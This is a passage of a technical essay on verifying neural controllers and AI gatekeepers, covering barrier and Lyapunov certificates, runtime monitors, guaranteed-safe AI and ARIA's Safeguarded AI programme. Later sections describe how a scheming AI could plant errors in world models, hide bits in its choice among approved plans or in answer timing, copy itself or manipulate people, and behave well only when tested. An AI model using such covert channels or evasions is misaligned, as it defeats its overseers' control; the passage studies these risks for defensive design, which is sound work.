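Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about. Even a small modern model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Hatfield-Dodds adds that treating the model's rounded numbers as exact makes the conclusions irrelevant.

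The point about rounding is too strong for a small controller with a safety margin, but the point about size is right for now. A model with a few billion parameters is at least 15 times the size of the largest network in VNN-COMP, and transformers are hard to verify at any size. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) call rigorous reasoning about general-purpose transformers an open question. They propose translating the models into weighted automata, simpler mathematical machines for which verification tools already exist.

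*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gets as far as GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, and checks whether the model's predicted next word stays the same under tiny changes to its internal representation of a text. The method widens its estimated bounds by a safety factor. With a factor of 2, there were no errors in 450 sampled checks, but this is not a proof. Even a proof of this property would be weak evidence about whether the model's advice is safe.

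One way to avoid verifying a large model's weights directly is to train a network that is easier to verify, for example by including the verifier's bounds in the training objective. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One network classifies 84% of the test images correctly, and for 66% of the test images a verifier can also prove that no shift of up to 2 brightness steps changes the answer. For a different network and shifts of up to 8 steps, the figures are 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these images correctly, so making a network verifiable reduces its accuracy even on such simple pictures. Some proofs also take too long to complete. For one of the networks, 14% of the checks did not finish within 1,000 seconds.

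Engineers can also distil the large model, which means training a small one to imitate it, and then verify and deploy the small one. The guarantee does not extend to the large model, so the small one must be good enough to do the job alone. ACAS Xu is similar, but its networks imitate a table. In the taxiing benchmark, researchers instead approximate the controller with a set of linear formulas and prove how far the network can deviate from them. They can then analyse the aircraft's movement using the formulas plus that margin, while the original network continues to steer.

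The third option is to replace the network with verified code, which AI can increasingly write. *Spec2Weights* (2026) takes a hybrid approach: a language model writes a network's weights from a specification, and the result is then certified. Hatfield-Dodds favours verified software wherever it does the job well, but doubts that explicit programs can match machine learning at what it does best. People who need those abilities will go on using networks. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks a rule that AI may only build tools would not last, because anyone can put a tool in a loop that asks it what to do next and carries out the answer.

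Whether conventional code can replace a neural network depends on the task. Conventional code can already estimate a taxiing aircraft's position, but a program that recognises unfamiliar obstacles in photographs would still need a specification with a formula for what an obstacle looks like.

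## Barrier and Lyapunov functions that are learned and then verified

Unlike the braking vehicle, most nonlinear systems have no short formula for the recoverable set, so some researchers train a neural network to mark its boundary. The envelope then contains a learned component of its own, but this network's inputs are physical quantities such as positions and speeds, as in ACAS Xu, so engineers can state exactly what it must satisfy and a program can check it. A network that passes is a certificate, a mathematical object that proves a property and is easier to check than to find.

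### Barrier functions and a drone in the wind

A barrier function B assigns a number to every state. Suppose a system moves in steps, from a state x to a next state x⁺. B proves that the system is safe if it satisfies three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 in every state where the system may start.
2. B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x⁺) ≤ 0.

The system starts in a state where B is zero or negative, and no step can take it to a state where B is positive. B is positive in every unsafe state, so the system never reaches one. The conditions concern only single steps, so nobody has to compute the system's path over a long flight. If the fallback is in control, the states with B(x) ≤ 0 can serve as the recoverable set of a Simplex system.

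For example, a drone follows a straight line, and x is its distance from the line in metres, negative on the left. In each step the controller halves the distance, and the wind pushes the drone by some amount w of at most 0.2 m in either direction:

x⁺ = 0.5x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.2

The drone starts within 0.5 m of the line, and there are walls 2 m away on both sides. Take B(x) = |x| − 1. This is a tiny neural network, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). At the start B is at most −0.5, and at the walls or beyond it is at least 1, so the first two conditions hold. The third requires a check of the network's two linear pieces:

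- If x is between 0 and 1, then x⁺ is between −0.2 and 0.7.
- If x is between −1 and 0, then x⁺ is between −0.7 and 0.2.

In both cases the drone ends the step within 0.7 m of the line, where B is at most −0.3. The certificate is valid.

If gusts can push the drone by 0.6 m, the same check fails, because a drone at 1 m can end up at 1.1 m, where B is positive. The drone is still safe in this wind, and B(x) = |x| − 1.5 proves it, because a drone within 1.5 m of the line ends the step within 1.35 m of it. A failed check therefore rules out one certificate but does not show that the system is unsafe. With gusts of 1.2 m, however, the drone can drift from 0.5 m to 1.45, 1.925 and then 2.16 m, hitting the wall in the third step. A proof that assumed gusts of at most 0.2 m would still be correct, but it would not rule out this crash.

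### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system is stable, meaning that it returns to a rest point after a disturbance. V must be zero at the rest point and positive everywhere else, and it must decrease with every step, so that V(x⁺) < V(x). In continuous time, the rate of change of V along the system's motion must be negative. V is like the energy of a pendulum that friction brings to a halt. For the drone in still air, V(x) = |x| works because each step halves |x|.

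Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) point out in *Neural Lyapunov Control* that a stable system can stray far before it returns to equilibrium, so stability alone does not guarantee safety. But if V falls throughout the region where V is below some level ρ, the system cannot leave that region. If the region also lies inside the safe set, V serves as a barrier function. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the system is sure to return to equilibrium, and researchers compare methods by how much of it each can verify.

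*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for systems with disturbances. Suppose each step shrinks V by at least a fraction κ, and a disturbance then adds at most v. A system that starts with V at most ρ keeps V at most ρ as long as v/κ ≤ ρ. For the drone κ is 0.5, so with ρ = 1 the guarantee holds for gusts of up to 0.5 m. This agrees with the earlier check, which passed at 0.2 m and failed at 0.6 m.

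### How a control barrier function filters commands

The drone's certificate holds for one particular controller, and if anyone retrains that controller, someone has to repeat the proof. A control barrier function avoids this by requiring only that some safe command exists in every state inside the boundary. Control engineers usually write it as h and make it positive inside the boundary, as in the Guardrails software on the X-62A. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, define it by two conditions. First, h is negative in every unsafe state. Second, wherever h is zero or positive, the system has a permitted command for which

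rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant (they also allow more general increasing functions of h). The system may approach the boundary, but more and more slowly, and at the boundary h may not fall at all.

A filter enforces this inequality while the system runs. At each moment, it replaces the generator's proposed command with the closest permitted command that satisfies the inequality. If the proposed command is permitted and already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged.

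For the braking vehicle, h can be the gap to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, or d − v²/10. At 20 m/s and with α = 1 per second, the inequality limits the acceleration to h/4 − 5 m/s²:

| Gap | h | Highest acceleration the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 72 m | 32 | 3 m/s², the most the network can ask for |
| 60 m | 20 | 0, so the vehicle may hold its speed |
| 45 m | 5 | −3.75 m/s², which is firm braking |
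| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s², which is full braking |

The Simplex module left the network's acceleration unrestricted until the gap was about 43.2 m, then braked fully. The filter intervenes earlier and more gently, and a larger α would make it intervene later. Both guarantees hold for any generator. But the filter's inequality assumes continuous correction, so software that updates ten times a second needs a small extra margin.

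### Training with counterexamples

Vertovec and colleagues note that sum-of-squares programming, an older way to find these functions, generally requires both the dynamics and the certificate to be polynomials. A neural network can represent many more functions, but ordinary training only makes it satisfy the conditions at the states in the training sample, so it may violate them at states in between.

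Chang and colleagues therefore train a Lyapunov function and a controller together in a loop:

1. A learner adjusts both to reduce a penalty, which adds up how badly they violate the Lyapunov conditions at the sampled states.
2. A second program, the falsifier, searches the whole region for a state that violates the conditions.
3. If the falsifier finds such states, the learner adds them to its sample and continues training. If the falsifier proves that there are none, the loop ends.

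The falsifier's last, unsuccessful search is the proof. It covers every state in the region and uses no facts about how the training went.

Their falsifier is dReal, a satisfiability solver, which determines whether a formula about real numbers has a solution. Here the formula describes a violation, so if dReal reports that no solution exists, there is certainly no violation. If it reports a solution, that solution may satisfy only a slightly loosened version of the formula. Such a false alarm is harmless because it just gives the learner another training example.

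The method worked on an inverted pendulum with two state variables, a balancing robot with two joints and four state variables, and a hovering ducted-fan aircraft with six state variables. Training took about 235 times as long for the robot as for the pendulum, and falsification took about 760 times as long. The team also had to relax the conditions slightly for the robot and the aircraft to avoid numerical problems in dReal. In every case they excluded a ball of states around the rest point, so the proof shows that the system gets close to rest but not that it settles there. For the robot, the radius of this ball is a fifth of the radius of the whole proved region.

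Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *Fossil 2.0*, turned the loop into a general tool for seven kinds of property, such as reaching a target while avoiding an unsafe region. They ran it ten times on each of 17 test problems. Sixteen had only two or three state variables, and the tool succeeded in at least nine of the ten runs on each. On the other, a safety problem with eight variables, seven runs succeeded, taking about two minutes on average. The network for this problem had only linear units, so the certificate was a linear function.

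The loop may never end, and Edwards and colleagues stop it after 25 rounds for most properties. A run that stops early produces no certificate, which is much better than producing an invalid one.

### Faster checks and networks trained for the checker

Satisfiability solvers become much slower as networks grow. The bound propagation and branch and bound of the previous section are faster, and they apply here with little change. The checker treats the controller, the dynamics and the certificate as one calculation, and it splits the state space into boxes instead of splitting on units. The region in which V is below ρ is rarely a box, so Li and colleagues have the checker prove that, for every state in a surrounding box, either V is at least ρ, or V falls and the next state is still in the box.

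In continuous time the checker also needs bounds on the certificate's slope, and Vertovec and colleagues worked out how to compute them. They compared their method with dReal on the same trained networks. For one control barrier function with two layers of 64 units, their method took 1.7 seconds and dReal took 635 seconds. Their method also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in under two and a half minutes, while dReal timed out. But another network with just two layers of 64 units took their method 36 minutes, because the checker had to examine three million regions.

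For ReLU networks, case splitting works too, as it did for the drone. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a condition that a network meets if and only if it is a valid barrier function, so the method can both prove and refute certificates. *Hyperlyve* (2026) is a sound and complete checker for Lyapunov functions represented by shallow ReLU networks.

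Training can also make a network easier to check. The counterexample loop removes violations but doesn't tighten the checker's bounds, so even a valid certificate may take hours to prove. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, use the bounds as the training penalty. They divide the state space into boxes and train the network until the checker's worst-case bound for each box is acceptable, splitting the boxes that remain difficult. The checker then starts from these boxes. The penalty must also reward a large region of attraction, because otherwise the network can satisfy the conditions by shrinking the region to almost nothing.

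They compared this with the counterexample method of *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) on a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. In the harder variant, the controller has to estimate the quadrotor's state from sensor readings, and the estimation errors count as extra state variables.

| | Six state variables | Eight state variables |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time, counterexample training | 1.1 hours | 8.9 hours |
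| Checking time, certified training | 49 seconds | 0.8 hours |
| Increase in the proved region | 16 times | 164 times |
| Boxes the checker examined | 154 million | 2.7 billion |
| Share of the state space considered that the region covers | About 1% | About 0.1% |

The shares in the last row are less bad than they look, because in eight dimensions a region 42% as wide as the whole space in every direction fills only 0.1% of it. The number of boxes is more worrying, since adding two variables multiplied it by 18. Without the boxes from training, the checker had not finished the harder variant after 12 hours.

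Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they, like earlier researchers, handled only low-dimensional systems. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) adds disturbances and faster checks, but still predicts that verification will become intractable once there are enough variables. These methods therefore suit the motion of a single vehicle but are far from handling a power grid or a crowd of pedestrians.

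*SCORE* (2026) handles a system with 500 state variables within ten minutes, in a test where the methods that combine neural networks with satisfiability solvers handled at most two. But it searches for violations at random and estimates statistically how bad the worst one could be, so its result is not a proof. The 500-variable system was also linear, and textbook methods find Lyapunov functions for linear systems directly.

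### Certificates written by a language model

In 2026 the best results on a broad set of problems came from certificates written as formulas rather than neural networks. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose a formula for the certificate and, where needed, a controller. Satisfiability solvers then try to prove each condition. If they fail, a language model writes a proof in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every step. The model may not alter the statement it has to prove.

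In one of their examples, a system with two state variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred on the point (2, 2). The model proposed a controller and the barrier 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the unit circle. Solvers proved three of the four conditions within seconds. The fourth condition, that the system moves inward everywhere on the circle, involves a cosine. The solver timed out on it, but the third attempt to prove it in Lean succeeded.

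The method verified 81 of 105 systems. On the 49 that Fossil 2.0 could also attempt, it verified 38 and Fossil 2.0 verified 8. Abate helped to develop both tools, so the comparison is probably fair to Fossil 2.0. The new method failed to verify two systems that older methods could, and Cao and colleagues suggest combining it with neural certificates.

A formula such as 1 − x₁² − x₂² also lets an engineer see at once which states it covers.

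### Certificates for random disturbances

The drone's certificate assumed a strict limit on the wind. Many disturbances have no such limit, and then the most that anyone can prove is that a failure is improbable. Researchers use a function called a reach-avoid supermartingale for this. To prove that a system reaches its target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least p, the function V must satisfy these conditions:

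- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 where the system starts.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Until the system reaches its target or an unsafe state, V falls by at least a fixed amount per step on average.

A quantity that is never negative, starts at 1 or less and does not grow on average has a chance of at most 1/K of ever reaching K. The chance of reaching an unsafe state is therefore at most 1 − p. Because V is never negative, it cannot keep falling forever, so the system must eventually reach its target if it stays safe.

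*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) trains such a function and a controller together in the same kind of counterexample loop. Training was unstable until the researchers pretrained the controller separately. To verify the result, a checker evaluates the conditions on a grid of states and uses a limit on the network's steepness to cover the states between grid points. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) favours flatter networks during training, because they allow a coarser grid.

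High probabilities are hard to verify this way. For p = 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 at the start to a million in the unsafe states, and a network that steep needs an extremely fine grid. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. With this and better estimates of steepness, they could consistently verify probabilities as high as 99.9999%. That still allows a one in a million chance of failure, a thousand times aviation's one in a billion, and the result depends on the model of the noise being right.

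### Checking a certificate during a satellite rendezvous

Most of the states a checker examines are states the system will never visit. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) point out that a grid with 100 points along each axis needs a trillion points for six state variables, while a single path through the same space needs only about 100. They therefore check the certificate while the system is running, rather than before deployment, in the area the system is about to enter.

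Their test case is a simulated satellite that approaches another one and must stay in its line of sight. The six state variables are its relative position and velocity, and the certificate is a ReLU control barrier function. Every 0.1 seconds, a monitor does the following:

1. It computes a region that contains every state the satellite could reach within a chosen time, given the limits on its thrusters.
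2. If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor does nothing more in this period.
3. Otherwise it finds the certificate's boundary between the satellite and the unsafe state, and checks the barrier conditions on the linear pieces of the network there.
4. If a condition fails, it triggers a fail-safe, such as a switch to a backup controller.

A conventional checker needed 50 seconds to verify a network with two layers of 8 units and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. For a network with eight layers of 16 units, it returned no answer within two hours. The monitor found violations in that network. It averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step for every network, even with a 20-second lookahead.

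The tradeoff is that the monitor's verdict covers only the next few seconds, whereas a conventional proof covers all future time. The results also depend heavily on how far ahead the monitor looks. The conventional checker had shown that another network, with sixteen layers of 16 units, was not a valid certificate. The monitor detected this in only 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, but in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Henzinger and colleagues reasonably conclude that even an incorrect certificate can be good enough in part of the state space. But these results also mean that the absence of a warning is weak evidence that the certificate is valid.

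Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the fail-safe may also come too late if the satellite is already close to the boundary when the monitor raises the alarm. Their theorem requires every check to finish within one period, but the experiments report average times, and checks near the boundary take the longest. The method needs a trustworthy fail-safe too. Like Black-Box Simplex, it replaces a proof at design time with a check at run time, but Black-Box Simplex always has a checked plan in reserve.

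### Why the training needs no trust but the model does

A bug in the training code can waste weeks, but it cannot get an invalid certificate past a sound checker. An invalid certificate can pass if the checker itself has a bug or if the definition of success is too loose. Cao and colleagues found that loose definitions are common. They took the certificates that five older methods had produced for 19 systems and checked them against the exact conditions, without tolerances or excluded regions. Only 11 passed. The solver's answer was inconclusive for four of the others, so some of those may be valid, but nobody has proved it.

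The checker also proves its result only for the dynamics it is given. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark from the 2026 verification competition in which a third network, trained to approximate a quadrotor, replaces the equations of motion. This makes checking easier because the whole calculation then consists of ReLU networks, but a successful proof shows only that the controller stabilises the approximation. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) tries to address this problem by bounding a learned model's error between the measurements it was trained on. Any such bound has to assume that the real system does not change too sharply between measurements, which the measurements alone cannot prove. Systems also change after certification, as parts wear out or loads shift. *VeRecycle* (2025) studies how much of a probabilistic guarantee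 still holds after such a change.

How a certificate is used affects what else has to be correct. The drone's barrier function does not have to run on the drone, because it is only part of a proof about the controller, and engineers can delete it afterwards. A filter, however, evaluates its control barrier function on board many times a second, so the trusted computing base includes the barrier network, the arithmetic of the processor that runs it and the sensors that supply the state.

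ARIA wants to use learned certificates in its gatekeepers, where the generator and the world would both be far more complicated than a quadrotor. As with the quadrotor, an AI system can search for the certificate and a small program can check it, but neither can detect that the wind is stronger than the model allows, so someone has to measure it.

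## The gatekeeper in guaranteed-safe AI

ARIA's gatekeepers belong to a broader proposal called guaranteed-safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. The seventeen authors include Clark Barrett and Alessandro Abate, who helped to develop Reluplex and Fossil 2.0. They want powerful AI systems to meet safety standards like those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and they argue that testing alone cannot show that a system does. Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though testers had evaluated it in detail for several months. A more capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

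### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed-safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on three components:

- The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. It should cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, be a sound overapproximation.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society would settle this by collective deliberation.
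- The verifier checks the AI against the specification, relative to the world model. It returns a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure.

In the formal version, a policy π chooses each action based on everything the AI has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a crash. The verifier computes or bounds this number, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range.

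For the braking vehicle, ψ could be the probability of hitting an obstacle during one trip. If engineers have measured how often the radar is wrong and by how much, m can include those probabilities. If they don't know how often the road will be wet, m can contain a separate distribution for every braking strength between 4 and 5 m/s², without ranking them by likelihood. The verifier then has to find a limit on the collision probability that holds for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. Nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do, but a model can include everything the pedestrian might do, and the verifier can require the vehicle to be safe in each case.

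They would rather model the world than try to understand the AI, and they use chess to explain why. The rules are much simpler than a program that plays well, so checking the program's moves against the rules is easier than working out how it chooses them. They acknowledge that this may not hold in every domain.

### Which checks count as a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, including automated searches for inputs that make the system fail. At levels 6 and 7, a program samples inputs in a way that would cover all the possible ones if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much is still uncovered when the program stops. Level 9 gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 does the same with a proof short enough for people to check. They think strong guarantees need level 8 or above.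 The Simplex proof for the braking vehicle reaches at least level 9, because it shows that the probability of a crash in the model is zero.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has a more lenient definition, since it also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the first thesis of ARIA's programme of that name, likewise accepts levels 7 to 9. A level 7 verifier could run for a week, report a low probability of failure, and still have missed the kind of failure that matters. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defends the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She concedes, however, that although such an estimate improves with more computation, nobody can trust it at any given moment. Engineers who wanted a gatekeeper to serve as a Simplex decision module would have to insist on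 level 8 or higher.

The other two components have their own scales. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect (level 1) to a model proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics (level 4). At level 5 there is no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. ARIA aimed for levels 2 to 4. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to a complete account of everything people might want. The three scales are independent, so a level 9 verifier can work with a level 1 world model, but its proof then applies only to the simulator.

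### Three designs that share the name

"Gatekeeper" can refer to three designs, which differ in what the gate checks and when. These differences determine whether the guarantee covers the software around a network or what the network has learned.

One design certifies a policy before deployment. Dalrymple describes a training process, such as distillation, that turns a powerful AI model into a neural network that is easier to verify. Other AI models then search for a proof that this network is safe in the world model, and the network is deployed only if a proof checker accepts the proof. For the braking vehicle, the proof would have to show that this network, with this camera and these brakes, never hits an obstacle. Like Bak and Tran's proof about ACAS Xu, this is a proof about learned behaviour, and the only envelope is the procedure that keeps uncertified networks out of the vehicle.

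A gate can instead check each output of an AI that nobody has verified. In the approach Dalrymple and colleagues propose, the AI cannot act on the world directly, because the verifier has to approve whatever it produces. They call this a core feature. One of their examples is DNA synthesis, where a gate would reject any sequence whose risk of harmful use might exceed a set limit. This is an envelope claim because the proof is about the sequence, not the AI that designed it.

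The distinction is less clear when the output is itself a neural network. ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2025) describes a securely boxed AI that trains a control system for a task such as managing an energy network, and supplies a proof that the control system is safe. Nobody has to trust the boxed AI, but the proof is about the control system's learned behaviour, as it would be if people had trained it.

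The remaining design checks at run time that a fallback can still recover. This is the Simplex rule, with the verifier as the decision module. The whole guarantee then comes from the envelope, unless the fallback is also a neural network.

| Design | When the gate acts | Envelope | Proof about learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify a policy | Once, before deployment | Procedure that blocks uncertified networks | The whole safety claim |
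| Check each output | Before the output takes effect | Box, verifier and proof checker | None, unless the output is a neural network |
| Check recoverability | Throughout operation | Monitor, switch and fallback | None, unless the fallback is a neural network |

The formal definition covers all three designs. A network combined with a gate and a fallback still chooses actions based on observations, so the combination counts as a policy, and the safety claim can be about the combination instead of the network. But the designs are not equally difficult. Certifying a policy means covering every state it might encounter, and the certificates in the previous section took a great deal of computation to check at eight state variables. Dalrymple notes that checking at run time is particularly useful when covering all cases in advance would take exponential computation.

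### What the proposal takes from runtime assurance

The recoverability check comes from runtime assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely disable the controller of a moving car, so a guaranteed-safe system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. For autonomous vehicles, they would give the backup a more limited specification and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings, so the backup's guarantee still holds when the main model's assumptions fail.

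In ARIA's first thesis, Dalrymple asks for a backup policy that takes over when the verifier cannot show that the main policy is safe. For a verifier fast enough to run in real time, Dalrymple cites the Black-Box Simplex paper by Mehmood and colleagues. In that design, a decision module checks each of the backup's plans before relying on it.

Ammann's defence uses Black-Box Simplex to answer two objections. One is that verifiers can cover only short periods, which would make their guarantees useless in practice. Ammann replies that the verifier has to check only about two steps ahead, because it needs to show only that the fallback could still recover. That is enough for the main controller's own actions, but the verifier must also establish that the recovery will succeed. Mehmood's team did this by simulating each plan until it reached a permanently safe state. A car can stop at the roadside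 within seconds, but recovery in a supply chain could take weeks, and the verifier would have to predict all of it.

Short periods do limit the damage from errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

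(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001, this comes to 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000. They suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Renewal alone does not help, because a hundred approvals of 100 steps each also give 37%. Renewal helps if a monitor detects when observations stop matching the model and triggers the backup in time. Both Dalrymple's group and Ammann want such a monitor.

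The other objection is that nobody can write an adequate safety specification for a complicated environment. Ammann answers that the verifier can check the main controller for recoverability, which is easier to verify than safety. This is less convincing, because whether a state is recoverable depends on which states are safe, and someone still has to specify those. Ammann's better reply is that the definition of safety can be narrow and cautious, ruling out certain states of a power grid without describing everything that people value.

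### What the proposal adds

Engineers could write the braking vehicle's two equations by hand, but ARIA had larger systems in mind, such as electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. So Dalrymple wanted frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to do much of the modelling. They would extract data from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and scientific papers, and discuss proposed changes with human experts, much as programmers review one another's code. The experts would have to audit the finished model, because every proof depends on it. Ammann opposes automating this step completely, since the model could then contain the AI's mistakes, or errors that a scheming AI had planted.

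Frontier models would also search for the proofs, which requires much less trust because a formally verified proof checker would reject any invalid one.

The fallback may also be learned. Dalrymple wanted to train a backup policy that satisfies the specification in a wider range of situations than the main policy, at some cost in performance. Black-Box Simplex can use unverified neural networks as its fallback, but only because it always has a checked plan in reserve. If a gatekeeper switches to its backup because verification has failed, it is too late to start verifying the backup. The gatekeeper therefore needs either a backup policy certified in advance, which requires a proof about learned behaviour, or a checked plan in reserve.

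Guaranteed-safe AI also has to deal with a more dangerous generator than an autopilot. Ammann is concerned not with AI systems that could discover new laws of physics purely by computation, but with ones that might copy themselves onto other computers or manipulate the people who talk to them. Such an AI could hide a message in a plan that meets the safety specification. If 1,024 plans would pass the gate, the AI's choice among them can carry ten bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

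This is why ARIA wanted the boxed AI to prove that its solution is unique as well as correct. The AI can then only give the one right answer or decline to answer, so it conveys at most one bit each time. Proving uniqueness is much harder, because most practical problems have many acceptable solutions. Engineers would have to single one out, perhaps the cheapest, and proving that no cheaper plan exists is usually harder than proving that a plan is safe. Ammann accepts a weaker version that only limits how much information the choice can carry. An AI could also send signals through how long it takes to answer, which neither a proof of uniqueness nor the noninterference theorem for seL4 rules out.

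Ammann recommends the approach for domains that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as the control of electrical grids. It does not suit chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safe conversation seems intractable.

### ARIA's programme from 2024 to 2026

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 and is due to end in 2027. Dalrymple, its first director, wanted to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one valuable application. A successful demonstration would help create a global consensus that developers can use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, provided those systems kept enough of the AI's economic value.

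The original plan had separate strands for tools, machine learning and applications. The machine-learning strand was to build the gatekeeper's AI components and train the policies. In April 2025 ARIA offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to plan this work. One non-profit organisation would then receive £18 million. It would need excellent security and governance, because people could use the same methods to train AI for harmful tasks.

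ARIA never made the £18 million award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities ARIA had planned to pay for would probably arrive soon anyway, so a dedicated team had become much less valuable. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants.

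By May 2026 Ammann was the programme's director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, Ammann gives the pace of AI progress as the reason for moving the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann adds that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

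ARIA has several reasons for starting there. One is that AI is making attacks easier. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), an ARIA call for proposals from the same month, cites a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that let attackers crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw. HACMS had already shown that verified software can withstand skilled attackers. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, was ARIA's incoming chief executive when it announced the change of plan. In the November interview, Dalrymple also argued that AI will change society sooner than expected and that work on software produces results faster than work on physical systems.

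The call offers £20 million. Three to six teams build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles. An independent red team spends one week of each cycle trying to break the software. The HACMS attackers had six weeks, but ARIA's red team can follow the development work throughout.

Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October 2026 as the next deadline for teams to apply to the programme, and each team can receive between £2.5 million and £3.5 million. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme under the research area "Trust Everything, Everywhere"; it was previously part of "Mathematics for Safe AI". Several of the theory projects have closed, but others continue, including Abate's project at Oxford on certifying AI agents and one at Birmingham on supermartingale certificates.

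### A return to conventional software?

The programme has largely gone back to proving properties of ordinary code, as HACMS did. The possible targets ARIA names are network defences for critical infrastructure, the proof tools themselves, and the software that runs AI models, which is ordinary code even though the models are neural networks.

The choice makes the world model much simpler. ARIA restricts its claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work by sending data to a computer, and argues that engineers can in principle describe everything that code on a given machine might do. Nobody can describe the customers of an electricity grid so completely. The restriction excludes other attacks, such as those that trick employees, compromise suppliers or exploit badly configured systems. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

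AI writes much of the code and the proofs, a role it did not have in HACMS. The proof checker is the gatekeeper, checking each output in the domain where such checks are easiest. Rejections are also easy to handle because the old software can keep running, although its flaws remain.

Later gatekeepers could also use the verified software, because they will need a box the AI cannot escape and a checker it cannot tamper with. Ammann still lists systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller among the programme's possible later applications, and expects neural certificates to help where no one can find a direct proof.

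Still, ARIA's reason for cancelling the machine-learning strand addresses only part of the strand's purpose. Better general-purpose models will probably be good at writing world models and finding proofs, and the recent proofs about Signal and the 123 open-source libraries support that expectation. But the strand was also meant to demonstrate, in simulation, a learned controller for a complex system that has verified safety limits and performs better than uncertified alternatives. Progress in frontier models does not provide that demonstration by itself, and the programme now has until the end of 2027 to work on it after cybersecurity.

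## Whether an AI gatekeeper meets the reference monitor conditions

A gatekeeper has to meet the same three conditions as Anderson's reference monitor. It must check everything the AI does, the AI must be unable to tamper with it, and people must be able to analyse it completely. These conditions are harder to meet for a general-purpose AI system than for an autopilot, mainly because a general-purpose system can act in many more ways.

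### Checking every action

An autopilot acts through a few actuators, such as the motors that move the rudder, so engineers can trace every wire to those motors and put the gate on it. An AI agent working on a computer can write files, send messages, install programs and start other agents, and it can use any of these to bypass a gate that does not cover them all.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) keeps the number of routes small by letting the AI pick only from a fixed list of action types. Conventional software then carries out or refuses each action. The proof replaces the AI with an imaginary component that may return any action on the list, with any details filled in. It covers everything this component might return, and therefore every possible AI, which makes the result an envelope claim. Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building AI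 agents, with four action types. The proof shows that the software reads files only inside one folder, uses only approved tools and stops after a set number of steps.

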